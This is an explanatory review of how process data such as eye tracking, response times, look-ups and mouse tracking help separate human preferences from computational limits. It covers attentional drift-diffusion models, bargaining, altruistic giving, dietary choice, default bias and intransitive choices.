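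Stated confidence can help show whether a fast choice comes from solving an easy problem or giving up on a hard one. In Gonçalves's model, someone who solves an easy problem is 99 per cent sure of the answer, while someone who gives up on a hard one is 58 per cent sure, although both answer in about half a second. Asking D and E how sure they are would not separate them, because both are 73 per cent sure of having picked the better snack. Asking how much they would mind getting the other snack might, because D has twice as much to lose. Neither question detects systematic error. Köszegi and Rabin's investor Fiona, who believes that tails is due after a run of heads, could be quite sure of a bad bet.

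Pupils widen with mental effort, so their size might distinguish someone who is thinking hard from someone who has given up. They also widen with excitement and in dim light, and an important choice may be exciting as well as difficult. Even a perfect measure of effort might reveal little about complexity. In Gonçalves's extension with variable effort, a person of given ability works equally hard every second on easy and complex problems, and changes only how long to continue. If people behaved like this, pupil size would be the same for D and E throughout the decision.

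## What does eye tracking add to choices and times?

The basic DDM treats the drift rate as constant throughout a decision. But people choosing between two snacks look back and forth between them, and they tend to choose the one they have looked at longer. If looking at a snack makes people more likely to choose it, the estimated drift rate depends partly on what they like and partly on where they happened to look. Eye tracking could then separate a preference from the effect of partial attention, which is a computational limit.

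### A drift rate that changes with gaze

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed the *attentional drift-diffusion model* (aDDM), in which a person discounts the option they are not looking at. If positive evidence favours the left option, the drift rate is

- d(V_left − θV_right) while the person looks left
- d(θV_left − V_right) while the person looks right.

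Here V is an option's value, d converts value into drift, and θ is the *gaze discount*, a number between 0 and 1. If θ is 1, gaze has no effect and the model is the ordinary DDM, while if θ is 0, the person ignores the option they are not looking at.

To test the model, the researchers asked 39 students who had not eaten for three hours to rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10. Each student then made 100 choices between pairs of snacks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They ate the snack they had chosen on one randomly selected trial. The ratings measured value independently of gaze during the choices. Among choices with the same difference in ratings, students more often chose the snack they had looked at longer.

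The researchers fitted the model to the even-numbered trials and checked its predictions on the odd-numbered ones. The best estimate of θ was 0.3, so a snack counted for 30 per cent of its value while the student was looking at the other one. This version fitted slightly better than the ordinary DDM (log-likelihood of −3,704 against −3,708). When the researchers fitted the model to each student separately, θ averaged 0.52 but varied widely, and it was at least 1 for four of the 39.

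The model also explains two patterns that the ordinary DDM does not. Students usually chose the snack they had looked at last, unless it was much worse than the other. Students who looked left first more often also chose the left snack more often, with a correlation of 0.38.

### How gaze can look like a preference

Suppose two snacks are both worth 5 to someone, and θ is 0.3. While this person looks left, the drift rate is d(5 − 1.5) = 3.5d. While they look right, it is −3.5d. If they spend 60 per cent of the time looking left, the average drift rate is 0.6 × 3.5d − 0.4 × 3.5d = 0.7d.

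If a person divides their gaze equally, their average drift rate is 0.65d times the difference in value. They would therefore need a true difference of 0.7/0.65, or about 1.1, to have the same average drift rate as the first person. An analyst with only the choices would conclude that the first person prefers the left snack. Response times would help little, because they depend largely on the same average drift. With the other parameters from the 2010 study, and treating the drift rate as constant at its average, the first person would choose the left snack 67 per cent of the time.

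An analyst who also has the gaze data can correct for this. If g is the share of viewing time spent on the left option, the average drift rate is

d × [(1 + θ)/2 × (V_left − V_right) + (1 − θ)(g − ½)(V_left + V_right)].

The first term reflects the preference and the second reflects gaze. Subtracting the second term leaves zero in the example, which is correct.

The gaze term grows with the total value of the options. With the same 60–40 split, two snacks worth 9 would produce a false preference of 1.9, and two snacks worth 1 would produce one of 0.2. If both snacks were worth −5, the person would seem to prefer the one they had looked at less. Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues found that when both options are good, people choose faster than the ordinary DDM predicts. The aDDM offers a possible explanation, which is that each shift of gaze changes the drift rate more when the options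 are worth more, so the evidence reaches a boundary sooner.

When the person looks at both snacks for the same amount of time (g = ½), the gaze term is zero, so an analyst can use the drift rate to tell which snack the person prefers without knowing θ. The analyst can estimate this drift rate from many choices between the same two snacks in which the person's gaze sometimes favours one and sometimes the other.

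Gaze that varies randomly from one choice to the next adds noise, which averages out over many choices, but a bright wrapper that always draws people's eyes to the same snack causes a systematic error. Swapping the snacks' positions would cancel the effect of a habit of looking left first, but not the effect of the wrapper.

The same confusion can arise when researchers measure attitudes to risk. In *Toward an attentional turn in research on risky choice*, Zilker and Pachur (2022) used the aDDM to simulate choices between a safe option and a gamble. The simulated people treated every prize and probability accurately, but in some simulations they looked more at the safe option. When Zilker and Pachur fitted cumulative prospect theory to the choices alone, these people seemed to overweight certainty. They also found links between uneven attention and apparent distortions of probability in data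 from real people. An analyst who had only the choices might recommend teaching people about odds, when it would be more useful to get them to look at both options.

### Does gaze cause choice?

The correction is valid only if looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it. If a person instead looks at the left snack 60 per cent of the time because they prefer it, the correction removes a real preference.

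The 2010 study contains some evidence against this possibility. Students were no more likely to look first at the snack they had rated higher. Looks between the first and the last were not significantly longer for snacks with higher ratings, though they were slightly longer when the snack was rated above the alternative. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel also simulated a rival model in which people look longer at whichever snack is ahead, but gaze has no effect on the choice. It reproduced the link between viewing time and choice only by producing too many separate looks. They still acknowledge that their data can't establish that gaze causes choice.

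In other settings, value clearly guides gaze. *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes that emerge with learning* reports an experiment in which two trained animals chose between pictures with a joystick. Their first look typically came within about 170 milliseconds of the pictures appearing, and it tended to go to the more valuable one. Where this happens, gaze is partly a result of preference, so correcting for gaze would remove some of the preference the analyst wants to measure.

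A better test is to manipulate attention. In *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed 61 people two circles filled with flickering dots. Half earned money according to how many dots their chosen circle contained at the next moment. The others judged which circle contained more dots on average. Just before the circles appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds at the left, right or centre. Participants knew the flash carried no information.

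The flash drew people's gaze and changed their choices. Among those choosing for money, moving the flash from one side to the other shifted the point of indifference by 11 dots, and the circles differed by at most 40 dots on average. Since each dot was worth the same wherever the flash appeared, choosing a circle with fewer dots because of the flash was a mistake.

The shift was 8 dots among those judging which circle had more dots. In a second experiment, 63 people saw the circles one at a time in the centre of the screen, so they did not need to move their eyes. Increasing the first circle's share of the viewing time from 33 to 75 per cent shifted the point of indifference by 39 dots in choices for money and by 33 dots in judgments of number.

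Attention shifted choices for money more than judgments of numbers, which Pleskac and colleagues interpret as evidence that attention increases an option's value as well as affecting how people perceive it. But most of the effect also appeared when people only judged numbers. For someone trying to recover preferences, whether attention also increases value matters less than the finding that it can change choices when the payoffs stay the same.

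Other researchers have tried to weaken the link between gaze and choice by stimulating the brain. Krajbich, Mitsumasu and colleagues (2021), in *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison*, used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in an area that helps control gaze and attention. They stimulated this area in 23 people and a control site at the top of the head in 22 others. Everyone then made 180 choices between two foods they had rated almost equally, either both high or both low.

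In the control group, viewing time was more strongly related to choice when both foods had high ratings, as the aDDM predicts. The coefficient on viewing time was 0.97 for low-rated pairs and 1.59 for high-rated pairs. In the group whose frontal eye field activity was reduced by stimulation, the coefficients were 1.28 and 1.19, so there was no such increase. The estimated θ was 0.74 in the control group and 0.90 in the stimulated group, while caution was about the same in both.

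The evidence for a difference in θ is weaker than these averages suggest, because the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups runs from −0.14 to 0.47, which includes zero. A test on the individual estimates gave a clearer result, but the statistical model had already pulled each person's estimate toward the group average, so such a test understates the uncertainty. The stimulation also changed how gaze was related to choice but did not control where people looked, so it does not fully settle whether gaze influences choice or choice influences gaze.

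*Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* adds that looking at an option amplifies signals of accumulated value in part of the frontal cortex. This fits the aDDM, but the evidence is also correlational.

### Looking at what one has already chosen

Pleskac and colleagues point out that if people chose snacks by reaching for them, their hands would move toward the chosen snack just before the choice. Nobody would conclude that the reaching created the preference. People may likewise look at a snack because they have already decided to take it.

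In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) investigated this possibility by reanalysing six studies of food choice, including the original one. They found that two predictions of the aDDM, which Krajbich had helped develop, fail.

The first prediction is that people's tendency to choose the snack they looked at last should be stronger when they like both snacks, because gaze has a larger effect on drift when the options are more valuable. In the four data sets that allowed a test, this tendency either weakened as the snacks' total value rose or did not change significantly.

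The second prediction is that the chosen snack's advantage in viewing time is larger when a choice contradicts the person's own ratings than when it agrees with them. According to the aDDM, someone who chooses the lower-rated snack has probably looked at it for an unusually long time, because its value alone would not have led them to choose it. None of the data sets showed a significant difference in this advantage between the two kinds of choices.

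Zylberberg and colleagues propose a model in which gaze has no effect on the decision. Evidence accumulates as in an ordinary DDM, except that the noise is greater when the snacks are more valuable. Once people have decided, they look at the chosen snack, usually before they press the key. The researchers fitted the model only to choices and response times, but it reproduced the tendency to choose the snack seen last. It also explains why people become increasingly likely to look at the chosen snack as the key press approaches. In the 200 milliseconds after the key press, when gaze could no longer affect the recorded choice, people spent a larger share of their viewing time on the chosen snack than in the 200 milliseconds before it.

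A weak point of the model is the delay before the eyes move. Zylberberg and colleagues set it at 0.35 seconds on average to make the model match the size of the effects, but the corresponding delay in monkeys is about 0.1 seconds. Other delays change the size of the predicted effects but not the general pattern.

The model also leaves part of the link between gaze and choice unexplained. Total viewing time predicts choices better in the real data than in the simulations. In trials with two or three looks, people were more likely to choose the first snack they saw if their first look at it was longer. A gaze shift after the decision cannot explain this, because the person then looked at the other snack before choosing. The researchers therefore combined the aDDM with a gaze shift after the decision, but the combined model still wrongly predicted that people would look longer at the snacks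 they chose against their own ratings.

The ratings may explain some of this failure. If they are inaccurate, or if people focus on different qualities of a snack when rating it than when choosing, some choices that seem inconsistent may match what the person wanted at the time. Zylberberg and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it for future work.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. A meta-analysis by Bhatnagar and Orquin, which Zylberberg and colleagues cite, found that manipulating attention typically moves choices by only 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split. The aDDM with θ = 0.3 implies a shift of 17 points in the earlier example of two equally good snacks and a 60–40 division of gaze. For the same division of gaze to shift choices by only 3 points, θ would have to be about 0.88, with the other parameters unchanged.

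| Gaze discount θ | Source of the figure | Left snack chosen | False preference for the left snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Group estimate in the 2010 study | 67% | 1.08 |
| 0.52 | Average of the individual estimates | 62% | 0.63 |
| 0.88 | Value that gives a 3-point shift | 53% | 0.13 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because experiments differ in how far they move people's gaze. But it shows how an analyst could overcorrect for gaze. Suppose the true θ is 0.88 and someone values the left snack at 5.25 and the right one at 4.75. If 60% of their gaze is on the left snack and 40% on the right, the average drift rate is 0.59d. An analyst who assumes θ is 0.3 would attribute 0.7d to gaze and wrongly conclude that the person slightly prefers the right snack.

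Leaving out the last look can reduce this risk, because that look is the most likely to follow the decision. But the remaining looks may still reflect a growing preference. A safer method is to estimate the effect of attention in an experiment that assigns viewing times, then use that estimate to adjust the analysis of choices in which people look freely.

### When looking is a sensible use of attention

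The aDDM does not explain why people should discount a snack when they look away from it. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) treats looking as a way of gathering information. In its model, people start with an uncertain expectation of how much they will enjoy each option and receive noisy evidence only about the option they are looking at. Each moment of looking and each shift of gaze carries a penalty, so people must decide where to look and when to stop.

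The best policy is to look where new evidence is most likely to change the choice, which usually means at an option whose value is still uncertain and seems close to that of its best rival. With three options, people should concentrate on the two that seem best. When people chose among three snacks, they did become less likely to look at the worst one as they deliberated. Gaze and choice then have a common cause, because people are more likely both to look at a snack that seems good and to choose it. Correcting for gaze is therefore riskier with three options than with two.

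With two options, the model can explain a preference for the one people look at longer only if their initial expectations are too low. As they look at a snack, their estimate of its value moves from the initial expectation toward the true value. If both snacks are better than expected, the estimate rises further for the one they look at longer.

Suppose again that two snacks are each worth 5, and that the initial expectation has as much weight as one second of looking. After t seconds of looking at a snack, the average estimate of its value is (expectation + 5t)/(1 + t). The table shows the estimates when someone looks at the left snack for 1.2 seconds and the right one for 0.8 seconds.

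| Initial expectation | Estimate for the left snack | Estimate for the right snack | Advantage of the left snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.73 | 2.22 | 0.51 |
| 2.9 | 4.05 | 3.83 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 8 | 6.36 | 6.67 | −0.30 |

Callaway and colleagues estimated that people's expectations were 58 per cent of the snacks' average rating, which corresponds to the second row. With this estimate, their model captured many features of how people looked at the snacks, but it predicted too weak a link between gaze and choice when there were only two options. Assuming an expectation of zero fixed this but made the link much too strong when there were three options.

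Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021), in *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, start from a similar idea but assume that people also learn a little about the option they are not looking at. In their model, looking at an option makes the evidence about it more reliable without directly increasing its value. To match human behaviour, the model had to assign more than 99 per cent of the incoming information to the option in view, and it also assumed an initial expectation of zero.

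That expectation may have been reasonable. In the 2010 experiment, students rated both appealing and unappealing snacks, but the researchers then removed those with negative ratings without telling the students. A student who expected an average snack would have underestimated the ones on offer. But over 100 choices, students had plenty of opportunity to notice that every snack was at least acceptable.

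Jang and colleagues found that the best policy earned more than the aDDM with its best boundary when both used information of the same quality. Rewards would have been higher still if people could divide their attention equally between the options at every moment. Narrow attention therefore reduces rewards in this model, even for someone who manages it as well as possible.

Zylberberg and colleagues found that both models, like the aDDM, wrongly predict that the effect of the last look depends on the snacks' total value. However, Jang and colleagues found that the effect of total viewing time in the data from the 2010 study was stronger for more valuable pairs, as their model predicts. The last look may be a poor test of how attention affects a decision if it often comes after the decision.

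Li and Ma (2021), in *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, offer another reason to favour an option seen longer, which is that people may dislike uncertainty. In their model, an option's utility is

estimated value − A × uncertainty,

where uncertainty is the standard deviation of the person's beliefs about the value, and A measures how much they dislike it. Looking longer always reduces uncertainty. Suppose the person in the table expects a value of 5, with an initial standard deviation of 2. After the same viewing times, both estimates average 5, but the standard deviation is 1.35 for the left snack and 1.49 for the right one. If A is 1, the left snack has an advantage of 0.14.

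Li and Ma's model fitted the original data better than the original aDDM but worse than a version of the aDDM whose boundary falls over time. Since their model also has a falling boundary, the comparison with the original aDDM does not show that aversion to uncertainty was responsible for the better fit.

### Is a gaze-driven choice an error?

If the aDDM is right, a choice that depends on where someone happened to look is an error, because the taste of the snack they eat will not depend on how long they looked at the alternative. Researchers can then use gaze data to separate what the person likes from the effect of partial attention, and an adviser could help by getting the person to look at both options equally.

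Callaway and colleagues argue that whether people's allocation of attention is a mistake depends on how far their sampling of information falls short of the best policy. A shopper who stops looking after two seconds may take the worse of two snacks and still have been right not to spend longer. But if the shopper has unjustifiably low expectations of the snacks, that is a systematic error, which better information about what the shop sells would correct. An analyst may still want to correct for gaze to estimate what the shopper would choose with unlimited time, but this doesn't require treating the actual decision as irrational.

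Li and Ma's account suggests that a choice influenced by gaze may reflect a preference for the option the person knows more about. An analyst who corrected for gaze would then remove part of the person's preference from the estimate. A clear description of both snacks would still help, because the person dislikes uncertainty and the description would reduce it.

If gaze only follows the decision, there are no gaze-driven choices to correct. Someone who looks longer at the left snack after deciding to take it has made no error, but the aDDM correction would wrongly treat the choice as an error. Gaze following the decision can't fully explain the correlation between gaze and choice, because experimenters can also change people's choices by controlling their attention. But it could account for much of the correlation when people look freely.

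Choices between disliked foods help to distinguish these accounts. Jang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people choosing between unappetising foods tended to avoid the one they had looked at for longer. The aDDM predicts this, and so does a model in which people start by expecting both foods to have a value of zero and then learn that both are worse. Aversion to uncertainty would make people favour the food they had looked at for longer, so it cannot explain the result by itself.

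An experimenter could separate the remaining two explanations by setting longer viewing times and then asking people to choose. If someone looks at the snacks in the table for 12 and 8 seconds instead of 1.2 and 0.8, the advantage from an initial expectation of zero falls from 0.51 to 0.17. In the aDDM, the average drift rate depends only on the share of time spent on each snack, so the bias in drift would not change. If the effect faded as both times increased, people had probably been acting on too little information. If it did not fade, giving them more time would not help unless they also divided their attention more evenly.

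## Has process data ever reclassified an apparent preference as an error, or an error as a preference?

Researchers have used process data several times to argue that a choice had a different cause than it seemed to. The most convincing example comes from bargaining, where offers that looked fair resulted mostly from a failure to look ahead. Others have made similar arguments about giving to strangers, eating unhealthy food and favouring familiar options. In the opposite direction, a group of economists has argued that some inconsistent choices that others attribute to noise reflect real preferences.

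### Generous offers in bargaining

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) had pairs of people bargain over a sum of money that shrank with each refusal. The first player proposed a way to split about $5.00. If the second player refused, that player could propose a split of about $2.50. If the first player refused that offer, they could propose a split of about $1.25. If the second player refused again, both got nothing.

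Players who care only about money can find the best opening offer by *backward induction*, which means starting from the last round. In that round, the first player could keep nearly all of the $1.25 available, because the second player would gain nothing by refusing. So in the second round, the second player would have to offer $1.25 of the $2.50 available, keeping $1.25. The first player therefore needs to offer only about $1.25 in the first round and can keep $3.75. In the experiment, the average offer was $2.11, much closer to an equal split of $2.50.

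These players may have wanted to be fair, may not have worked out how little they could offer, or may have worked it out but expected the other player to refuse a low offer. To find out, the researchers hid the three amounts behind boxes on a screen and recorded which ones players opened. *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* (Crawford, 2006) reports that 19 per cent of players never opened the second-round box and 10 per cent never opened the third. Neither group could have calculated the best offer, which is the difference between those two amounts. Players spent 60 to 75 per cent of their looking time on the first amount and only 5 to 10 per cent on the third. They mostly moved from earlier rounds to later ones, whereas backward induction requires the reverse order.

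These records do not rule out a preference for fairness, because a player who wants an equal split whatever the later rounds hold has no reason to open the other boxes. Johnson and colleagues therefore told players that they were facing a computer that would play like a rational, self-interested person. Someone who had been generous only out of fairness should now offer $1.25, but the average offer fell only to $1.84. The researchers then taught players backward induction, without telling them which boxes to open, and the average fell to $1.22.

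Replacing the human opponent with a computer therefore lowered offers by 27 cents, and training lowered them by another 62 cents. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited computation explains most of the departure from the best offer and fairness explains some. The look-ups support this. According to Crawford, they changed only a little when players faced the computer, but after training they came close to the order that backward induction requires. Untrained players who looked ahead more made or accepted offers somewhat closer to $1.25, but this relationship was weak.

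The 27 cents is not a clean measure of fairness because, as Crawford points out, the computer also removed uncertainty about how the opponent would play. Training may have had a second effect too, because players who are taught that the answer is $1.25 can infer that the experimenter wants them to offer it. But players offered the computer $1.84 before any training, when they had little reason to be fair to it and had been told that it was rational. Most of them had probably not worked out how little it would accept.

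Computational limits did not fully explain the offers, however. Johnson and colleagues also had trained players bargain with untrained ones, and offers were about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. Fairness or doubt about what an untrained opponent would accept could explain why offers did not fall further.

### Are some generous acts mistakes?

Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, argue that people sometimes give money to anonymous strangers by accident. Such giving seems to show that the giver cares about the stranger, because the stranger has no chance to reply and so, unlike in bargaining, the giver has no refusal to avoid. In their experiment, each of 51 men decided 180 times whether he and a partner would get $50 each or one of them would get more than $50 and the other less. They chose the generous option 21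 per cent of the time.

The researchers fitted a DDM in which the drift rate toward accepting a proposal is

w_self × (own payment − $50) + w_other × (partner's payment − $50),

and the boundary falls over time. On average, the weight on a man's own payment was about six times the weight on his partner's. Suppose a man with these weights can take $40 and give his partner $100. In units of the smaller weight, the proposal is worth 6 × (−10) + 50 = −10, so he should refuse. If noise carries the evidence to the wrong boundary, he accepts and looks generous. Since the selfish option is the right one for him in nearly every choice, nearly all his mistakes will be generous ones.

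Hutcherson and colleagues fitted the model to half of each man's choices and used it to predict the other half. The predictions correlated at 0.94 with how much the men gave and at 0.96 with their average response times. The model also explained why generous choices were slower (2.30 seconds versus 2.13) without assuming that the men had to restrain a selfish impulse. Men with lower boundaries, or boundaries that fell faster, gave more even after the researchers controlled for the weights the men placed on the two payments. Someone who saw only the choices might have concluded that these men cared more about others.

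To estimate how many choices were errors, the researchers treated each man's fitted weights as his true preferences. By this standard, on average, 49 per cent of each man's generous choices and 10 per cent of his selfish ones were errors. Some men were hardly ever generous, so these averages do not mean that half of the money given away was given by mistake.

In a further test, the computer reversed 40 per cent of choices at random, which the men knew could happen. A man who had realised his mistake should be relieved to see it undone. Scans measured activity in a brain region that responds to rewards. Activity when a choice was reversed, relative to when it was carried out, was higher after generous choices than after selfish ones (p = 0.02). This gap was wider in men whose generous choices were, according to the model, more likely to be errors than their selfish ones (correlation 0.43).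 But a man who gives out of duty, or to think well of himself, may also be relieved to have chosen generously and kept the money. The analysis allowed for the amounts received, but it could not tell this relief from relief at a corrected mistake.

The estimate of 49 per cent depends even more on the definition of an error. The model contains only two motives, with fixed weights, so any choice that reflects a third motive counts as noise. Hutcherson and colleagues found that the model fitted less well when a proposal required a sacrifice, and that the fit improved when the weights could depend on which of the two people would receive more. The simple model therefore left something out, although they report that the change did not alter their main conclusions.

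The weights also change with what people are thinking about. Tusche and Hutcherson (2018), in *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, fitted a similar model to data from 49 people under different instructions.

| Instruction | Generous choices | Weight on own payment | Weight on partner's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond naturally | 29% | 0.0082 | 0.0010 |
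| Do what is ethically right | 50% | 0.0070 | 0.0047 |
| Think about the partner's feelings | 67% | 0.0037 | 0.0059 |

A sacrifice that looks like a mistake under the weights in the first row can be the right choice under those in the last row. The instructions may have made people attend to a payment they had been neglecting, or may have changed what they wanted, and the fitted weights do not show which. Weights can also vary for reasons other than error. *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* (Bas, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found that some people gave more weight to a recipient who seemed to deserve help. An analyst who fitted a single set of weights to all the choices of such a person would mistake some deliberate giving for noise.

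### Haste and the other person's payment

If mistakes tend to be generous, hurrying people should make them give more. Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, tested this in a similar task, giving 60 people either 1.5 or 10 seconds for each choice. People chose generously 36.5 per cent of the time when hurried and 41.1 per cent when not. This small decrease did not appear in two replications with 65 and 49 people, so haste had no consistent effect on generosity.

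Eye tracking suggests why. For the first 0.3 seconds of a hurried choice, people looked more at their own payment than at their partner's. The people who did this most were the least generous, especially when hurried. Haste may therefore increase a fairly selfish person's generosity by making their choices more random, but also reduce it by leaving them less time to take in what their partner would receive.

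Teoh and colleagues fitted a version of the aDDM, the model in which attention changes the drift rate. In their version, a payment has no influence until the person has looked at it, and after that it has less influence while the person is looking elsewhere. Early gaze and the person's overall preferences together explained how generosity changed under time pressure. Changes in the weights, which would have suggested a separate set of instinctive preferences, did not explain this shift. So someone who makes a selfish choice in a hurry may not have taken in the partner's payment.

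But the preferences estimated from the model also predicted where people looked first. If a person looks at their own payment because they care most about it, their selfish choice reflects a preference. To test whether attention itself changed choices, the researchers made people look at the partner's payment instead of their own. This increased generosity under time pressure. The payments were the same whichever one people had to look at, so attention must have caused the change. With ten seconds, people had time to consider both amounts, and where they had to look made no difference.

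### Does health matter too little or too late?

*Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed...* (Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2015) suggests that someone who picks a chocolate bar over an apple may care about health but take longer to bring it to mind, even though the choice looks like a preference for taste over health.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to eat a biscuit. Its taste adds 1 unit of evidence per second in favour of eating it, and its effect on health adds 1.5 units per second against. If both count from the start, the evidence moves against the biscuit at 0.5 units per second, and the person refuses it. Now suppose that the weights on taste and health stay the same, but taste starts to count after half a second and health after one second. Leaving out noise, the balance is 0.5 in favour after one second. If the person decides when the balance reaches a boundary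 of 0.4 in either direction, they have already taken the biscuit. If the boundary is 1, they are still undecided when health starts to count, the balance then moves against the biscuit, and they refuse it after four seconds.

Sullivan and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 28 students to measure when taste and health each began to affect their food choices. The students had fasted for four hours and had just read a short text on healthy eating. They rated 160 foods for taste and health, then made 280 choices between pairs of foods, using a mouse for some and a keyboard for the rest. In the mouse trials, they had to keep moving the cursor toward the food they wanted. The researchers divided each movement into 101 steps and estimated how strongly the differences in taste and health affected its direction at each step.

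On average, taste began to influence the movement about 195 milliseconds before health did. When one food was tastier and the other healthier, students chose the healthier one 25 per cent of the time, but individual rates ranged from 2 to 78 per cent. Students whose health lag was longer chose the healthier food less often, and the lag explained 39 per cent of the differences between students in how often they chose it.

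A low weight on health can look like a delay. If health enters at the same time as taste but has a smaller effect, that effect will take longer to stand out from the noise in the movements, so students who care less about health will seem slower to consider it. For 32 per cent of the students, health never had a detectable effect. In the main analysis, Sullivan and colleagues treated these students as if health had come in just after the choice, but a student who did not care about health at all would produce the same record. Without these students, the lag explained 29 per cent of the differences.

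A second measure in the paper addresses this problem. It finds when each attribute reached 10, 20 and so on up to 90 per cent of its final influence on each student's movement, then extends the curve back to zero. Because it measures influence relative to its final size, it depends much less on the weight. On this measure, the lag explained only 13 per cent of the differences, and the result was just short of conventional significance (p = 0.059). The least biased estimate is therefore the lowest in the published range of 13 to 39 per cent, and it could be due to chance.

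Sullivan and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate how quickly people consider health from how difficult they find it. Their measure of self-control assumes that every choice of the tastier food is a failure, so it misclassifies a student who fully considered health and still wanted the chocolate bar.

Later studies added interventions or more participants. In *Calorie Labeling Promotes Dietary Self-Control by Shifting the Temporal Dynamics*, a mouse-tracking experiment with 178 people, participants made healthier choices when they saw calorie information. According to the title, the labels worked by changing when health enters the decision. But labels may also tell people things they did not know or remind them that health matters, so healthier choices alone do not show that timing was the cause. Sullivan and the neuroscientist Scott Huettel later studied 79 young adults.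 In Neuroscience News' *When Taste and Healthfulness Compete, Taste Has a Hidden Advantage*, Sullivan says that health is "slower for your brain to estimate".

When Tusche and Hutcherson told people to focus on health, healthy choices rose from 44 to 79 per cent. The fitted weight on health rose from about zero to 0.0121, and the weight on taste fell from 0.0163 to 0.0044. Their model had no separate starting times for the two attributes, so if people were slow to consider health, the model would have fitted a low weight on it. But considering health sooner should not by itself have reduced the weight on taste by almost three-quarters, so the instruction must have done more than remove a delay.

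A forced wait would be a better test, provided people keep thinking about the food. In the biscuit example, someone with a boundary of 0.4 who must deliberate for three seconds ends with a balance of −0.5 and refuses. A wait would not change the choice of someone who gives health little weight.

### A head start for the usual favourite

A person's general tastes can also distort a particular choice. Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione (2016), in *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, studied this with food, music and magazines. Twenty-four people rated individual items, such as albums, and then chose between items from two categories, such as jazz and rock. The researchers announced the two categories before each block of nine choices. They called the item from the category with the higher average rating the *default*, the one a person would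 take without considering the particular items.

When the two items had equal ratings, people chose the default about 66 per cent of the time, and they were 357 milliseconds faster when choosing it. An analyst might conclude that they liked the default items more than the ratings implied, which would mean a higher drift rate toward the default in a drift diffusion model (DDM). Alternatively, people may have a starting-point bias, meaning that they lean toward the default before they have weighed the items.

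A head start for the default matters less as evidence accumulates, while a difference in drift continues to affect the decision, so a head start predicts a smaller bias in slow choices. People did show less bias toward the default when they took longer. Lopez-Persem and colleagues then compared models with no bias, a biased drift rate and a biased starting point, and estimated a probability of 0.997 that the starting-point models described people best. The head start was also larger when a person's average ratings of the two categories were further apart.

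Gaze could also have explained the bias, because people might have looked more at items from their favourite category. The researchers tracked the eyes of a second group of 23 people and found almost the same bias. People looked longer at whichever item they chose, by 81 milliseconds when it was the default and by 41 when it was the alternative. An aDDM without a head start for the default could not reproduce the bias.

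The process data therefore support reclassifying part of an apparent liking for an item as a head start. It is less clear whether the head start is an error. Suppose someone rates a rock album and a jazz album at 60 each, but rates rock albums at 70 on average and jazz albums at 40. If the ratings are unreliable, the rock album is probably the better of the two for this person. Giving equal weight to the rating and the category average would put the albums at 65 and 50. This difference should affect the drift rate, but the model comparison is evidence against a drift-rate effect as the main explanation. Leaning toward rock at the start can still be a sensible use of what the person knows, especially when the choice is not worth much thought. Lopez-Persem and colleagues suggest that the head start may save resources while also causing a bias.

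In the study by Lopez-Persem and colleagues, the default came from each person's own tastes, so they could not compare groups that had different defaults but similar preferences. In the vaccination study that Benkert and colleagues analysed, the researchers assigned the default, so the groups should have had similar preferences. Lopez-Persem and colleagues could have tested the head start more directly by announcing the categories in some blocks and not in others. Without the announcement, people could not lean toward a category before the items appeared, but they would like the items just as much.

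### When inconsistent choices are not noise

In all these cases, researchers argue that an apparent preference comes at least partly from a computational limit. The opposite argument, that an apparent error is a preference, starts from choices that break the rules of rational choice. One such rule is *transitivity*, which requires someone who prefers a to b and b to c to prefer a to c. People often choose in cycles, taking a over b, b over c and c over a. Researchers have disputed for decades whether these cycles reflect preferences or noise.

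*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to test whether cycles in people's choices reflect preferences or errors. If noise causes a cycle, the person should be close to indifferent in at least one of its choices, and therefore slow to make it. The paper examines two existing sets of repeated choices between gambles, and counts a choice as fast if its average time was below the person's median.

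| Data set | Possible cycles per person | Cycles in people's majority choices | Cycles made up only of fast choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Stober and colleagues | 95 | 19.5 | 10.6 (54%) |
| Kalenscher and colleagues | 306 | 47.2 | 42.6 (90%) |

If each choice in a three-way cycle independently had a 50% chance of being fast, all three would be fast in only one cycle in eight. Noise near indifference is therefore unlikely to explain most of these cycles.

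For a stricter test, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to people whose preferences may not be transitive. Under the theorem, a person prefers the option that is ahead at every deadline. The extension replaces the difference between two fixed utilities with a strength of preference for each pair of options, and these strengths need not be consistent across pairs. If every choice in a cycle meets the theorem's condition, no set of fixed utilities with noise that averages to zero can explain the cycle. They report that a substantial share of the cycles in both data sets pass this test.

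The test can also rule out changing moods, another common explanation for cyclic choices. Suppose someone has three equally common moods, in which the utilities of a, b and c are (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Their preferences are transitive in every mood, but they choose a over b, b over c and c over a two-thirds of the time. In each pair, the option chosen less often has a utility advantage of 2 when it is chosen, while the other has an advantage of only 1. If larger advantages produce faster choices, the less frequent option is ahead at early deadlines and Theorem 1 reveals no preference, so a cycle that passes the test must have another cause.

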